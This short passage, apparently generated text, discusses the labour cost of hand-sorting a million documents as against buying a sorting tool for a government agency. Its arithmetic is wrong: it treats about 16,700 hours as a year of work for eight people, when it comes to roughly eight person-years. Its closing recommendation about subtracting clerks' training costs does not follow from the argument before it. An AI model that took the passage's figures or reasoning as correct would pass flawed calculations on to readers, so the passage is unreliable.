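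If sorting a document takes a clerk one minute, sorting a million takes about 16,700 hours, or a year of full-time work for eight people. Without the eight clerks, unsorted mail would pile up and appeal deadlines would pass whenever the agency stopped the tool. A manager might then reasonably decide that a faulty tool was better than none. The agency should therefore subtract the cost of the clerks' training and practice time from its expected savings before deciding whether to buy the tool.
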